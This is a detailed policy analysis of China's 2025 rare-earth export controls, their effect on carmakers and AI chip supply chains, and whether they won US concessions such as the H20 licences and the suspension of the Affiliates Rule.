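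Beijing's controls left out most of the rare-earth trade by weight. Neodymium needed no licence, nor did neodymium magnets made without the two heat-resisting metals. MOFCOM later exempted electronic components and products made from the controlled magnets, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, so a finished hard drive could be exported without a licence. Lanthanum needed no licence either. American oil refineries depend on it to make petrol and jet fuel, and the United States has taken about 64 percent of China's lanthanum oxide exports since 2023, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

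### How a company gets a licence

The procedure comes from China's State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect that December.

1. The exporter in China checks whether its product is on the control list, and can ask MOFCOM if it is unsure.
2. It sends MOFCOM the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and documents certifying who will use the product and for what. MOFCOM can ask for other papers too.
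3. MOFCOM grants or refuses the licence within 45 working days of accepting the application.
4. The exporter shows the licence to customs officers, who hold the goods without it.
5. After shipping, the exporter reports on the goods' arrival, installation and use.

An ordinary licence covers one shipment to one end user and lasts at most a year. Exporters with regular customers and a working compliance system can apply for a general licence, which allows repeated shipments for up to three years. If the customer or the use changes, the exporter has to stop shipping and apply again.

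MOFCOM can take much longer than 45 days without breaking the regulation. The 45 days start when the ministry accepts an application, which may be some time after the exporter sends it. Time spent consulting experts or inspecting the end user's premises doesn't count. Cases that go to the State Council, China's cabinet, or to the Central Military Commission have no deadline. A buyer may therefore wait for months without receiving a refusal to appeal against.

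Customs officers also caused delays. Under the April announcement, they hold goods while they question a declaration. All rare-earth permanent magnets share one customs code, according to the metals data company SMM (2025), so the code alone does not show which ones contain dysprosium or terbium. Magnets that needed no licence could be delayed along with those that did.

CSIS estimated that by mid-June MOFCOM had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications it had received. CSIS interpreted the delay as a way to bring Washington back to the negotiating table. The timing alone doesn't prove that, because the 45-working-day review of an application accepted on 7 April, the first working day after the announcement, would have run until about the second week of June. A new licensing office overwhelmed by applications might have stopped Ford's production line unintentionally.

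The customs figures are better evidence of intent. The United States took about 13 percent of China's magnet exports in 2024 but less than 4 percent in May 2025. An overworked office would have slowed everyone's orders, but American buyers lost far more than others did. MOFCOM may have needed longer to check American customers for military connections, though, so some doubt remains.

From June 2025 the EU collected evidence of the delays by having companies report licence requests and customs problems, first through a survey and then through the European Commission's *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025). By December, China Services Info was reporting that Beijing promptly approved applications for civilian use. That is compatible with CSIS's estimate, because the estimate covered the first ten weeks.

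### The October rules

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM published a much broader set of controls. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 57 号* (2025) added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list from 8 November. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025) covered machinery for processing rare earths and specified the sizes of the extraction tanks and roasting kilns. The ministry also required licences for mining, refining, magnet-making and recycling technology. According to Pillsbury's summary, it defined technology exports so widely that teaching, joint research and hiring could all count.

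The most ambitious rule applied outside China. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another, in three situations:

- the goods contained listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value;
- a foreign plant had made them with Chinese rare-earth technology;
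- the goods had originally come from China.

MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025) covers goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology even if they contain no Chinese rare earths. Georgetown University's English translation adds the requirement that the goods also contain Chinese rare earths. Under the Chinese text, an Australian refinery that used Chinese know-how to extract dysprosium from Australian ore could have needed a Chinese licence to export the dysprosium.

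Press reports, including TrendForce's *China’s Toughest Rare-Earth Rules Hit Global Chip Supply* (2025), said the 0.1 percent threshold applied to any foreign-made item. MOFCOM's shorter list covered sputtering targets, magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium, and parts, components and modules that contain those magnets, but not chips. However, MOFCOM also wrote a letter for suppliers to pass down the chain, in which it required a licence for any independently usable product above the threshold. Companies had good reason to worry about which version officials would enforce.

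Because the threshold depends on value, cheap parts would reach it more easily than expensive machines. A $1,000 motor reaches it with $1 worth of the listed materials, while a $200 million chipmaking machine would need $200,000 worth. A $30,000 AI chip would need $30 worth, far more than the traces a thin film leaves on it.

Chips and AI came into the rule as final uses of the listed goods. MOFCOM would decide "case-by-case" on applications for goods that buyers wanted for any of these purposes:

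- developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below;
- developing or producing memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- making the production equipment, testing equipment or materials for those chips;
- research and development of AI "with potential military uses".

The 14-nanometre limit covers all the leading AI chips. The memory limit describes the flash chips in solid-state drives, which have hundreds of layers of storage cells, and doesn't mention the high-bandwidth memory next to an AI processor. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found the thresholds almost identical to those in American chip controls. MOFCOM also planned to refuse, in principle, companies at least 50 percent owned by firms on its lists. Washington had adopted the same ownership test in the Affiliates Rule ten days earlier.

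The AI clause is narrower than many headlines suggested. It covers research and development, does not mention running finished models or building data centres, and is not a ban. But MOFCOM did not define "potential military uses", and almost any capable general-purpose model might have some. Under the preceding article, MOFCOM would in principle refuse goods for "improving potential military capabilities", so an official who disliked an AI company's application could have treated it under either article.

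A MOFCOM spokesperson said foreigners had passed Chinese rare earths to military users and described the new controls as limited in scope, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The ministry promised licences to applicants who followed the rules. Applicants had little chance to test that promise, because Beijing suspended the October controls on 7 November under the trade truce. Exports of the five new elements would have needed licences from the next day, and the 0.1 percent rule would have applied from 1 December. Only the rule on goods originally from China had begun to apply abroad, and it lasted about four weeks. The shortages companies experienced in 2025 came mainly from the April controls.

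### What ran short in 2025

Magnet exports roughly halved in April and halved again in May, when they reached their lowest monthly level since February 2020, GDN Online reported. Shipments to the United States almost stopped. They recovered quickly after the London talks in June and were back to the previous year's average in July, according to S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025). The later figures below come from Lv and Jackson's *China's October rare earth magnet exports fall, but US shipments surge* (2025) and Reuters' *China Rare-Earth Exports to US, Japan Fell in December* (2026). Those marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in the same reports.

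| Month | Magnet exports to all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2024 | about 4,850 | about 620 |
| May 2025 | 1,238 | 46 |
| July 2025 | 5,577 | 619 |
| September 2025 | 5,774 | about 420 |
| October 2025 | about 5,470 | 656 |
| November 2025 | about 6,150 | about 580 |
| December 2025 | 5,952 | 564 |

China's magnet exports fell by only 1.3 percent over the whole year, but its exports to the United States fell by 20.3 percent. The spring shortage was severe but short, and buyers outside the United States later made up most of their missed orders.

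Smaller monthly changes are hard to interpret. Total exports fell by 6.1 percent in September, before Beijing announced its new rules. An analyst quoted in Kitco's *Fall in China's exports of rare earth magnets stokes supply chain fears* (2025) took the year's swings as a sign that China knew the strength of its position. But exports to the United States rose by more than half in October, when Beijing made its toughest announcement. Those shipments probably left under licences that MOFCOM had granted earlier.

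The shortage doesn't show in export figures for all rare earths combined. The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025) reported that total exports rose 23 percent in May 2025. They rose 12.9 percent in 2025 as a whole, to 62,585 tonnes, the most since at least 2014, according to Mining Weekly's *China's 2025 rare earth exports hit highest since at least 2014* (2026). Much of that weight is cheap, uncontrolled materials such as lanthanum, which jet engine makers can't use in place of yttrium.

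Magnet data leave out magnets inside imported products. The Center on Global Energy Policy cites an estimate that each electric car motor needs 1 to 2 kilograms of magnet material. The United States imported 451,575 electric cars in 2025. With one motor each, those cars contained roughly 450 to 900 tonnes of magnet material, equal to 8 to 15 percent of China's direct magnet shipments to the United States. Most of the cars came from countries that buy magnets from China, so a magnet shortage in Germany or Mexico could also cause a shortage in the United States.

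CSIS recorded that, besides Ford's stoppage, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car and several European parts suppliers closed plants or production lines. Other companies were mainly worried about future stoppages. The head of the German magnet maker Magnosphere warned that carmakers could be idle by mid-July, and Mercedes-Benz planned to stockpile parts even though it reported no direct restrictions. European chip companies said in June that they were weeks from halting production. Magnet exports had rebounded by July, easing the pressure on carmakers before many of those deadlines.

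Buyers of the heavy metals themselves waited much longer for relief. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to the United States fell by about 75 percent in 2025 and did not begin to recover until March 2026. Manufacturers use yttrium in coatings that protect jet engines from heat. Metals consultants told Keen and Georges (2026) that small but important shipments of materials such as dysprosium had dried up, while the larger trade in magnets looked normal. The remaining exports went to fewer countries than before.

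Buyers outside China paid the largest premiums for yttrium, terbium and dysprosium, because few refiners outside China could supply them. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo estimated that Western refined compounds cost five to six times as much as Chinese ones. Part of that gap came from China's lower production costs, not from the controls.

Weapons makers faced the strictest treatment. In December 2024, four months before the rare-earth licences, MOFCOM prohibited exports of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also threatened to hold accountable anyone, in any country, who passed such goods on to them. Pillsbury lists that ban among the controls that stayed in force during the truce. Given the ban's wording, MOFCOM would almost certainly refuse an openly military order, whereas a carmaker could expect a licence sooner or later.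 The effect on weapons production is harder to measure because contractors have reasons to keep their stocks and shortages secret.

### How much AI hardware depends on these materials

AI chips depend on rare earths mostly because the machines that make the chips do. CTech reported that equipment from ASML and Applied Materials needs rare earths for precise lasers, magnets and other critical components. Motors in these machines use strong magnets to help position a silicon wafer to within a few nanometres. Data centres also use rare earths, along with gallium and germanium, two other metals on which China imposed separate controls.

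| Material | Use in AI hardware | Chinese control in 2025 | Stocks or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium magnets | Motors in chipmaking machines | Licence from April | Months of stock at ASML; some alternatives |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect etching machines | Licence from April | Few refiners outside China |
| Cerium | Polishing wafers | None | Producers outside China |
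| Neodymium magnets | Moving the arm in a hard drive | Finished drives exempt | Solid-state drives, at a higher price |
| Erbium | Boosting light in long fibre links | Licence due in November, then suspended | Hard to replace |
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links; efficient power supplies | Banned for US buyers until November | Silicon in many power supplies |
| Germanium | Optical fibre; some transistors | Banned for US buyers until November | Recycling; refiners in Canada and Belgium |

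ASML's machines are the hardest to replace, so its rare-earth supplies matter more than most companies'. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2025 that the company had materials for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. Reuters (2025) reported that Dassen also said ASML had alternatives, but that he was more worried about the next three years.

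TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, appeared safer. Cliff Hou, a senior executive, said it had enough rare earths for one to two years, according to Wccftech. Hou saw switching to suppliers outside China as the main difficulty, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says China's rare-earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact*. A rumour that TSMC had only 30 days' supply came from a Beijing press conference where a reporter cited unnamed foreign media. The Deep Dive's *Is TSMC’s Rare Earth Supply Really About To Run Out?* (2025) found no company filing to support it, and Taiwan's economy ministry expected no significant effect on chipmaking.

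Executives have reasons to reassure their customers, so these estimates call for some caution. Others in the industry were less calm that month. One American chip executive feared the new licences could halt production completely, while another worried first about magnet prices. Both were guessing, and Beijing suspended the rules before most of them took effect.

The gallium and germanium ban is a better test because it lasted about eleven months. During that time Nvidia's revenue kept growing, and American companies kept building data centres. But the ban covered only sales to the United States, and the main factories for AI chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, where buyers could still apply for licences. A ban on all buyers would be far more dangerous, especially for gallium, because China produces nearly all of the world's new supply.

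### Why carmakers felt it first

A rare-earth cutoff would take longer to affect AI than cars. Carmakers keep small stocks of parts, so Ford stopped production within weeks. If ASML ran out of magnets, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already had. New machines would arrive late, and AI developers would notice only when the extra chips they expected didn't arrive. A shortage of spare parts is a more immediate risk, because a factory that can't repair a machine loses output at once.

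Chip companies also have more money to solve the problem. Their machines contain small amounts of rare earths relative to their price, so ASML could pay many times the normal rate for dysprosium with little effect on its costs. But higher prices attract supply only if someone outside China can refine the metal, so new refineries would help more than money in a cutoff lasting several years.

In 2025, the controls therefore put pressure mostly on carmakers, an unintended result of stock levels, and on weapons makers, the intended target. The suspended October rules were a greater threat to AI companies than anything that happened in the spring. Under those rules, MOFCOM could approve magnets for a carmaker and withhold the same magnets from a company that builds chipmaking machines.

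## Whether rare earths bought the 2025 chip concessions

Between July and December 2025, Washington withdrew its curbs on chip-design software, agreed to license the H20, suspended the Affiliates Rule and decided to let China buy the H200. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the only one of these decisions that the evidence clearly supports crediting to rare earths, although Beijing could restrict magnet exports throughout those months.

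### The dispute over the Geneva deal

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May, when tariffs of more than 100 percent threatened to stop much of the trade between the two countries. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each government agreed to suspend most of its new tariffs for 90 days, leaving a rate of 10 percent. China promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April, but neither side promised anything about chips.

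The two governments could read China's promise differently. China had started requiring export licences for rare earths on 4 April, so American officials expected it to drop or relax the requirement. But the requirement applied to every country, and China's commerce ministry presented it as ordinary regulation of goods with military uses. On 14 May the ministry said it would suspend its April blacklistings of American companies for 90 days, according to the law firm White & Case. It kept the licensing requirement for rare earths.

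Fortune (2025) reported that on 30 May Trump accused Beijing of breaking the deal, and that American officials confirmed slow rare-earth licences were one of their complaints. Beijing, for its part, objected to guidance BIS had issued on 12 May, the day the two governments published the Geneva statement, warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Rhodium Group believes this guidance prompted Beijing to hold back licences. That may help explain why approvals were so slow, but not the licence requirement itself, which was already five weeks old when BIS issued the guidance.

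### Chip-design software as a bargaining counter

Washington responded by restricting goods that China needed. In late May BIS wrote to Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence, requiring them to get a licence before selling electronic design automation software to customers in China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test chips before manufacture. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that BIS had normally used such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, but these covered a whole country. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). BIS also restricted jet-engine parts, nuclear materials and ethane, a raw material for China's chemical industry.

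In its letter to Cadence, BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a different reason on television on 11 June. He said China had used magnets as leverage and the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report, says the Commerce Department imposed some of the curbs without telling other agencies that normally take part in such decisions. Officials were prepared to lift at least some of the curbs if China approved all the licences, and to add more if it didn't.

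Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described the proposed exchange on 9 June, as talks opened in London. He expected Washington to ease some export controls as soon as Chinese negotiators shook hands on releasing rare earths. But he ruled out Nvidia's most powerful chips, and he counted the H20 among them. "That would be a new thing," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls in Exchange for China Easing* (2025).

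The negotiators settled the details by 24 June, and on 27 June MOFCOM confirmed that China would approve eligible applications and the United States would lift its restrictions. Lutnick described the American side of the deal as taking down "our countermeasures". On 2 July BIS told Synopsys that it had cancelled the software restrictions, effective immediately (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens had restored its Chinese customers' access by 3 July (Siemens, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). Washington also lifted its curbs on ethane and jet engines.

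Washington's withdrawal of the software curbs was not a real concession, because it returned the rules to where they had been in early May. Beijing had threatened a loss and asked for relief, and Washington did change its policy, but it would not have imposed the curbs without the magnet dispute.

Beijing did gain a precedent, because American officials had openly traded away a control that BIS had justified on military grounds. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, had no strong view on whether these particular controls mattered for security, but he thought the administration had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls". Trump had done something similar in 2018, when he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's request. In 2025, however, officials made the exchange part of their trade strategy and talked about it on television.

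China may have offered more than magnets in return for access to American chip-design software. In mid-July its market regulator approved Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, an American engineering-software company, on conditions that included guarantees of supply. Rhodium Group suspects that Beijing allowed the merger as part of the exchange. It infers this from the timing and the regulator's history of blocking chip mergers. Neither government has described such a bargain.

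### Who won the H20 licences

On 14 July Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China again. Officials' explanations of the decision are hard to reconcile.

Lutnick linked the lifting of the H20 curbs directly to rare earths. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters on 15 July, in a report carried by Malay Mail. The same day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the April restriction on the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. When an interviewer asked whether this was a quid pro quo, he said only that it was "all part of a mosaic".

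Five weeks earlier, just after taking part in the London talks, Bessent had told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025) reports that he cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was tightening China's access to chips.

MOFCOM rejected Lutnick's account on 18 July. Wang (2025) translates the full statement in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. MOFCOM said that Washington had already lifted, in early July, the restrictions discussed in London, and had then "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales.

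All of these officials had reasons to give a slanted account. Members of both parties in Congress were attacking the decision, so Lutnick and Bessent needed to show that the United States had received something for the chips. If MOFCOM had agreed that the H20 was part of an exchange, it would have implied that Beijing owed magnets in return and that its licences were a form of pressure. The ministry instead used the same statement to ask Washington to remove more restrictions and to complain about the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips.

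The June statements are more reliable because Hassett and Bessent made them before anyone had to defend the reversal. Bloomberg also reported at the time that chips of this kind were not up for negotiation in London. Bessent's July account of the Geneva and London talks is therefore probably wrong, unless he misled the Senate. Negotiators could still have privately added the H20 to the deal before they finished on 24 June, and neither government has published the full terms.

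China had resumed magnet shipments to the United States before the H20 announcement. Shipments returned to their 2024 average in July, and Washington had completed its side of the published exchange at the start of that month. The H20 concession was therefore not needed to restart the trade, but it may have helped keep magnets moving, because MOFCOM could slow its licences again at any time.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump between the June denials and the July announcement. He had been lobbying against the restriction since April, and Nvidia had estimated that it would cost the company $15 billion in revenue. The restriction was also easy to reverse. Rhodium Group notes that BIS had imposed it by letter and never published a rule, although BIS had told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

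Bessent also gave a commercial reason. He said the government would approve the sales if it judged that Huawei already made an equivalent chip, and he suggested that Huawei did. But in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, told Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Even if Bessent was right, Huawei's progress doesn't explain why Washington restricted the chip in April and released it in July.

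Beijing's response also casts some doubt on Lutnick's version. Within a month Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20 for government-related work, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had called the chip neither advanced nor safe, as Gordon reported. If Beijing had used its best leverage to get the H20, one might expect it to have welcomed the chip. Chinese companies were keener, and two people told Reuters that the announcement had set off a rush to buy it. Beijing could also have valued the precedent more than the chips.

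Huang's lobbying is the most likely explanation for the timing and the choice of the H20. The trade talks probably made the decision easier, since Trump wanted better relations with Xi and his officials could present the sale as part of a bargain. If so, rare earths were a secondary factor, but the public evidence doesn't show that Washington would have kept the restriction without China's rare-earth controls.

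The practical effect depended on how many chips China received. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told Reuters that a million H20s could greatly reduce or even eliminate America's lead in AI. According to S&P Global (2025), Nvidia warned its Chinese customers that supplies were limited because it had lost manufacturing capacity at TSMC after the April restriction.

### The price Nvidia paid

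On 11 August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. He said Huang had asked him to ease the restriction, and that he wanted Nvidia to pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release". Trump asked for 20 percent and Huang negotiated him down to 15, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in its previous financial year, so 15 percent of similar sales would be about $2.6 billion.

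The payment was a bargain between Trump and Nvidia. It was not a concession to China, because Beijing gained nothing from it and it made the chips less profitable for Nvidia to sell. Trump described the licences as a favour to Huang, which helps explain the July decision. He also called the H20 obsolete. If he believed that, he would have seen little loss in licensing it, and even a weak threat from Beijing could have persuaded him.

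### The suspension of the Affiliates Rule

Washington may also have made a much less visible concession during the summer. In late July, the Financial Times reported that BIS officials had been told to avoid tough moves against China during the trade talks. The administration also wanted to protect Trump's chances of meeting Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's summary of the report, *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). It is hard to know how much of this restraint came from fear for magnet supplies and how much from Trump's wish for a summit.

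The Affiliates Rule was among the measures BIS had ready. Officials had drafted it by June and were debating how to publish it without disrupting the talks, according to Bloomberg. They announced it on 29 September. The rule closed a gap in the American trade blacklist that had let listed companies buy through unlisted subsidiaries. BIS would add up the shares held by all listed owners, so a firm owned 30 percent by one blacklisted company and 25 percent by another would count as 55 percent owned and face the same restrictions. The rule covered 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin Global's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025).

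China announced its October controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Negotiators then met in Kuala Lumpur and worked out the truce that Trump and Xi approved on 30 October. MOFCOM's statement on the talks paired Washington's commitment to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year with Beijing's commitment to suspend the 9 October controls for the same period. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, by the law firm Jones Day, also describes the Chinese suspension as given in exchange for the American one.

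For the other concession, Beijing had published a threat with specific dates, its ministry announced the exchange, and Washington carried out its part within two weeks. No comparable evidence exists for the H20, where we have to rely on officials' later recollections of what they had meant.

It is also unlikely that Washington would have suspended the rule anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had prepared it for months and published it despite the risk to the talks. Companies complained about the work of tracing their customers' owners, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) states that BIS suspended the rule without considering public comments. BIS identified no fault in the rule and scheduled it to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

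Without China's October controls, the Affiliates Rule would probably have stayed in force. Beijing stopped it by suspending rules that had mostly not taken effect, and it kept the April licences. The German Marshall Fund pointed out that the truce put both countries back where they had been before September. On that view Beijing gained nothing, because each side had only withdrawn a new measure. But the Fund also expected Chinese officials to conclude that escalating in order to de-escalate had worked.

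Washington had leverage too. Beijing may have suspended its October controls partly to avoid Trump's threatened tariff, which Washington dropped under the truce (Lowenkron, 2025, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*). But the tariff was another bargaining counter, which Trump had never collected, whereas the Affiliates Rule was a security measure that the administration had wanted before the autumn dispute began.

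The suspension's benefit to blacklisted companies is uncertain. BIS estimated that it would save exporters 245 licence applications over the year, few compared with the 20,000 affected firms. But this figure understates the effect, because many sellers would have stopped dealing with those firms without applying for a licence. Eight Democratic senators complained that blacklisted companies could again exploit a loophole to buy American technology, according to *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. BIS could still blacklist subsidiaries one at a time.

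### What China gave in return

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what Beijing had promised. Besides suspending the October controls, China would:

- issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers;
- end its investigations of American chip companies;
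- suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March;
- let the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips, resume exports;
- restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl;
- buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028.

In return, Washington cut its fentanyl-related tariff by ten percentage points, kept its higher reciprocal tariffs suspended and paused its measures against Chinese shipping. The deal covered so many items that nobody can say exactly what each was worth. MOFCOM's version makes the bargain clearer because it matches the two sides' concessions on tariffs, on export controls and on shipping.

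American officials announced a considerably larger Chinese concession than Beijing did. The White House described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. In its statement on the Kuala Lumpur talks, MOFCOM did not mention general licences and offered to suspend only the October measures. By suspending them, Beijing withdrew a threat that was three weeks old. The general licences would have been worth much more, because they could have relieved American companies of the delays they had faced since April.

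### Blackwell and the other requests Washington refused

In August, Trump said he wouldn't make a deal to let China buy the full version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, but might make one if Nvidia "enhanced it in a negative way", The National (2025) reported. The day before he met Xi, he said he would discuss the B30A, a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H20.

Trump's advisers talked him out of raising Blackwell sales with Xi, according to *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, warned that the sales would strengthen China's data centres and threaten national security, and Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also objected. Trump told reporters after the talks that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says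 Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025).

Those who think Beijing's leverage is narrow cite this refusal, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the request came from Huang and there is no sign that Beijing had offered magnets in return for Blackwell. The refusal does show that Huang's access to Trump was not always enough, and that advisers who were preparing other concessions to secure magnets still thought Blackwell too valuable to sell.

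High-bandwidth memory is a better test because Beijing reportedly asked for looser controls on it. Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted this as part of a trade deal, according to Malay Mail's *China wants US to ease AI chip restrictions before possible Trump-Xi summit* (2025). The controls were making it harder for Huawei to build its own AI chips. One insider quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) said that relaxing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's leading chip manufacturer.

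The published terms of the truce don't mention this memory or the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, which MOFCOM had objected to in July. Beijing may not have pressed either request in Kuala Lumpur, where its negotiators were trying to get a new American rule removed. Still, it did not get two things it wanted for its chip industry at a time when its threat was unusually strong.

### The H200 decision

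On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent payment. He excluded Blackwell chips and their planned successor, Rubin. Of that year's chip decisions, this one potentially gave China the most computing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, provided 5.16 times as much processing power per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. A Chinese company could therefore get about twice as much processing power for its money from the H200 as from the H20.

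There is little sign that Beijing bargained for the US decision to allow Nvidia H200 shipments to China. Trump said he had "informed" Xi, who had responded positively, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. He named no Chinese concession in return. In October, two people familiar with the Chinese market had told Reuters that Beijing did not want to settle for inferior chips and expected domestic companies to catch up with the H20 soon, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025).

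The domestic explanation is stronger. Huang had long lobbied for access to the Chinese market, and Trump spent weeks discussing the H200 with his advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Officials saw the H200 as a compromise after Trump had refused to allow Blackwell sales, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The deal also gave the government a larger share of sales than it had negotiated for the H20.

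Rare earths could still have influenced the decision even if Beijing made no demand. The April licence requirement remained in force, and an administration worried about magnets might offer something to keep relations calm. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to reciprocate as one of his two reasons for selling some chips to China. His remark makes it harder to rule out rare earths, but he did not claim that Beijing had asked for the H200 or that it would have restricted magnets if the US had refused to sell the chip.

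### The four tests applied

The table applies the tests of threat, demand, movement and likely alternative to each American decision. It omits the imposition of the software curbs and the Affiliates Rule because both tightened American policy.

| US decision in 2025 | Did Beijing threaten a loss? | Did it demand this? | Did policy move? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back new controls, summer | Yes | No public demand | Yes, for some months | Unclear; Trump also wanted a summit |
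| Lifting the software curbs, July | Yes | Yes | Only back to the rules of early May | Without the dispute there would have been no curbs |
| Promising H20 licences, July | Yes | Disputed | Yes, reversing the April restriction | Quite possibly, because of Nvidia |
| Taking 15 percent of H20 sales, August | Not over this | No | No further easing | Yes, once sales resumed |
| Suspending the Affiliates Rule, November | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a year | Unlikely |
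| Allowing H200 sales, December | Only in the background | None known | Yes, well beyond the H20 | Probably |

Most of these results fit Rhodium Group's prediction that Washington would sell China more finished chips while keeping the controls that limit Chinese production. Selling the H20 and H200 helped Nvidia compete with Huawei, while releasing high-bandwidth memory would have strengthened Huawei. The exception is the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which Nvidia's interests do not explain. The suspension made it easier for blacklisted Chinese companies, including Huawei, to buy through their affiliates.

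The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the concession Beijing most clearly won with its rare-earth controls, but it probably mattered less for AI than the H200 decision. BIS already restricted advanced AI chips for buyers anywhere in China, so the rule would have added more to US controls on other technology. The H200 decision offered Chinese developers far more computing power, but the evidence that it was part of a bargain over rare earths is much weaker.

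## Whether the leverage lasted through 2026

Washington's concession on the Affiliates Rule, a one-year suspension, was due to expire in November 2026. Washington extended it by two months, then about a week later issued a major new control on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips. Beijing promised countermeasures, but in late November it extended its own relief instead. Washington was also paying for mines and magnet plants that could weaken Beijing's threat later in the decade.

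### The H200 and rented chips

Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese officials had told customs officers not to admit Nvidia's H200 chip, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large technology companies. By February, Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to Chinese buyers.

Beijing had a reason to discourage H200 purchases, since each one could take an order from Huawei. Its reluctance makes it less likely that Chinese negotiators had used rare earths to obtain the chip. The US decision to allow sales could still matter if Beijing changed its mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales would help China build better frontier models and that the policy is hard to enforce.

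Chinese developers could also get computing power by renting American chips in other countries. A company in Beijing could send its training data to a data centre in Malaysia and get back a finished model without importing any hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such access "a path of least resistance" for buyers restricted by the chip controls.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the gap dated from 2009, when BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. It could therefore stop Nvidia from shipping a chip to Shanghai, but a company there could still legally use the same kind of chip remotely in Johor.

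In May 2025, BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to many of the countries with data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The replacement took 18 months. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to such data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

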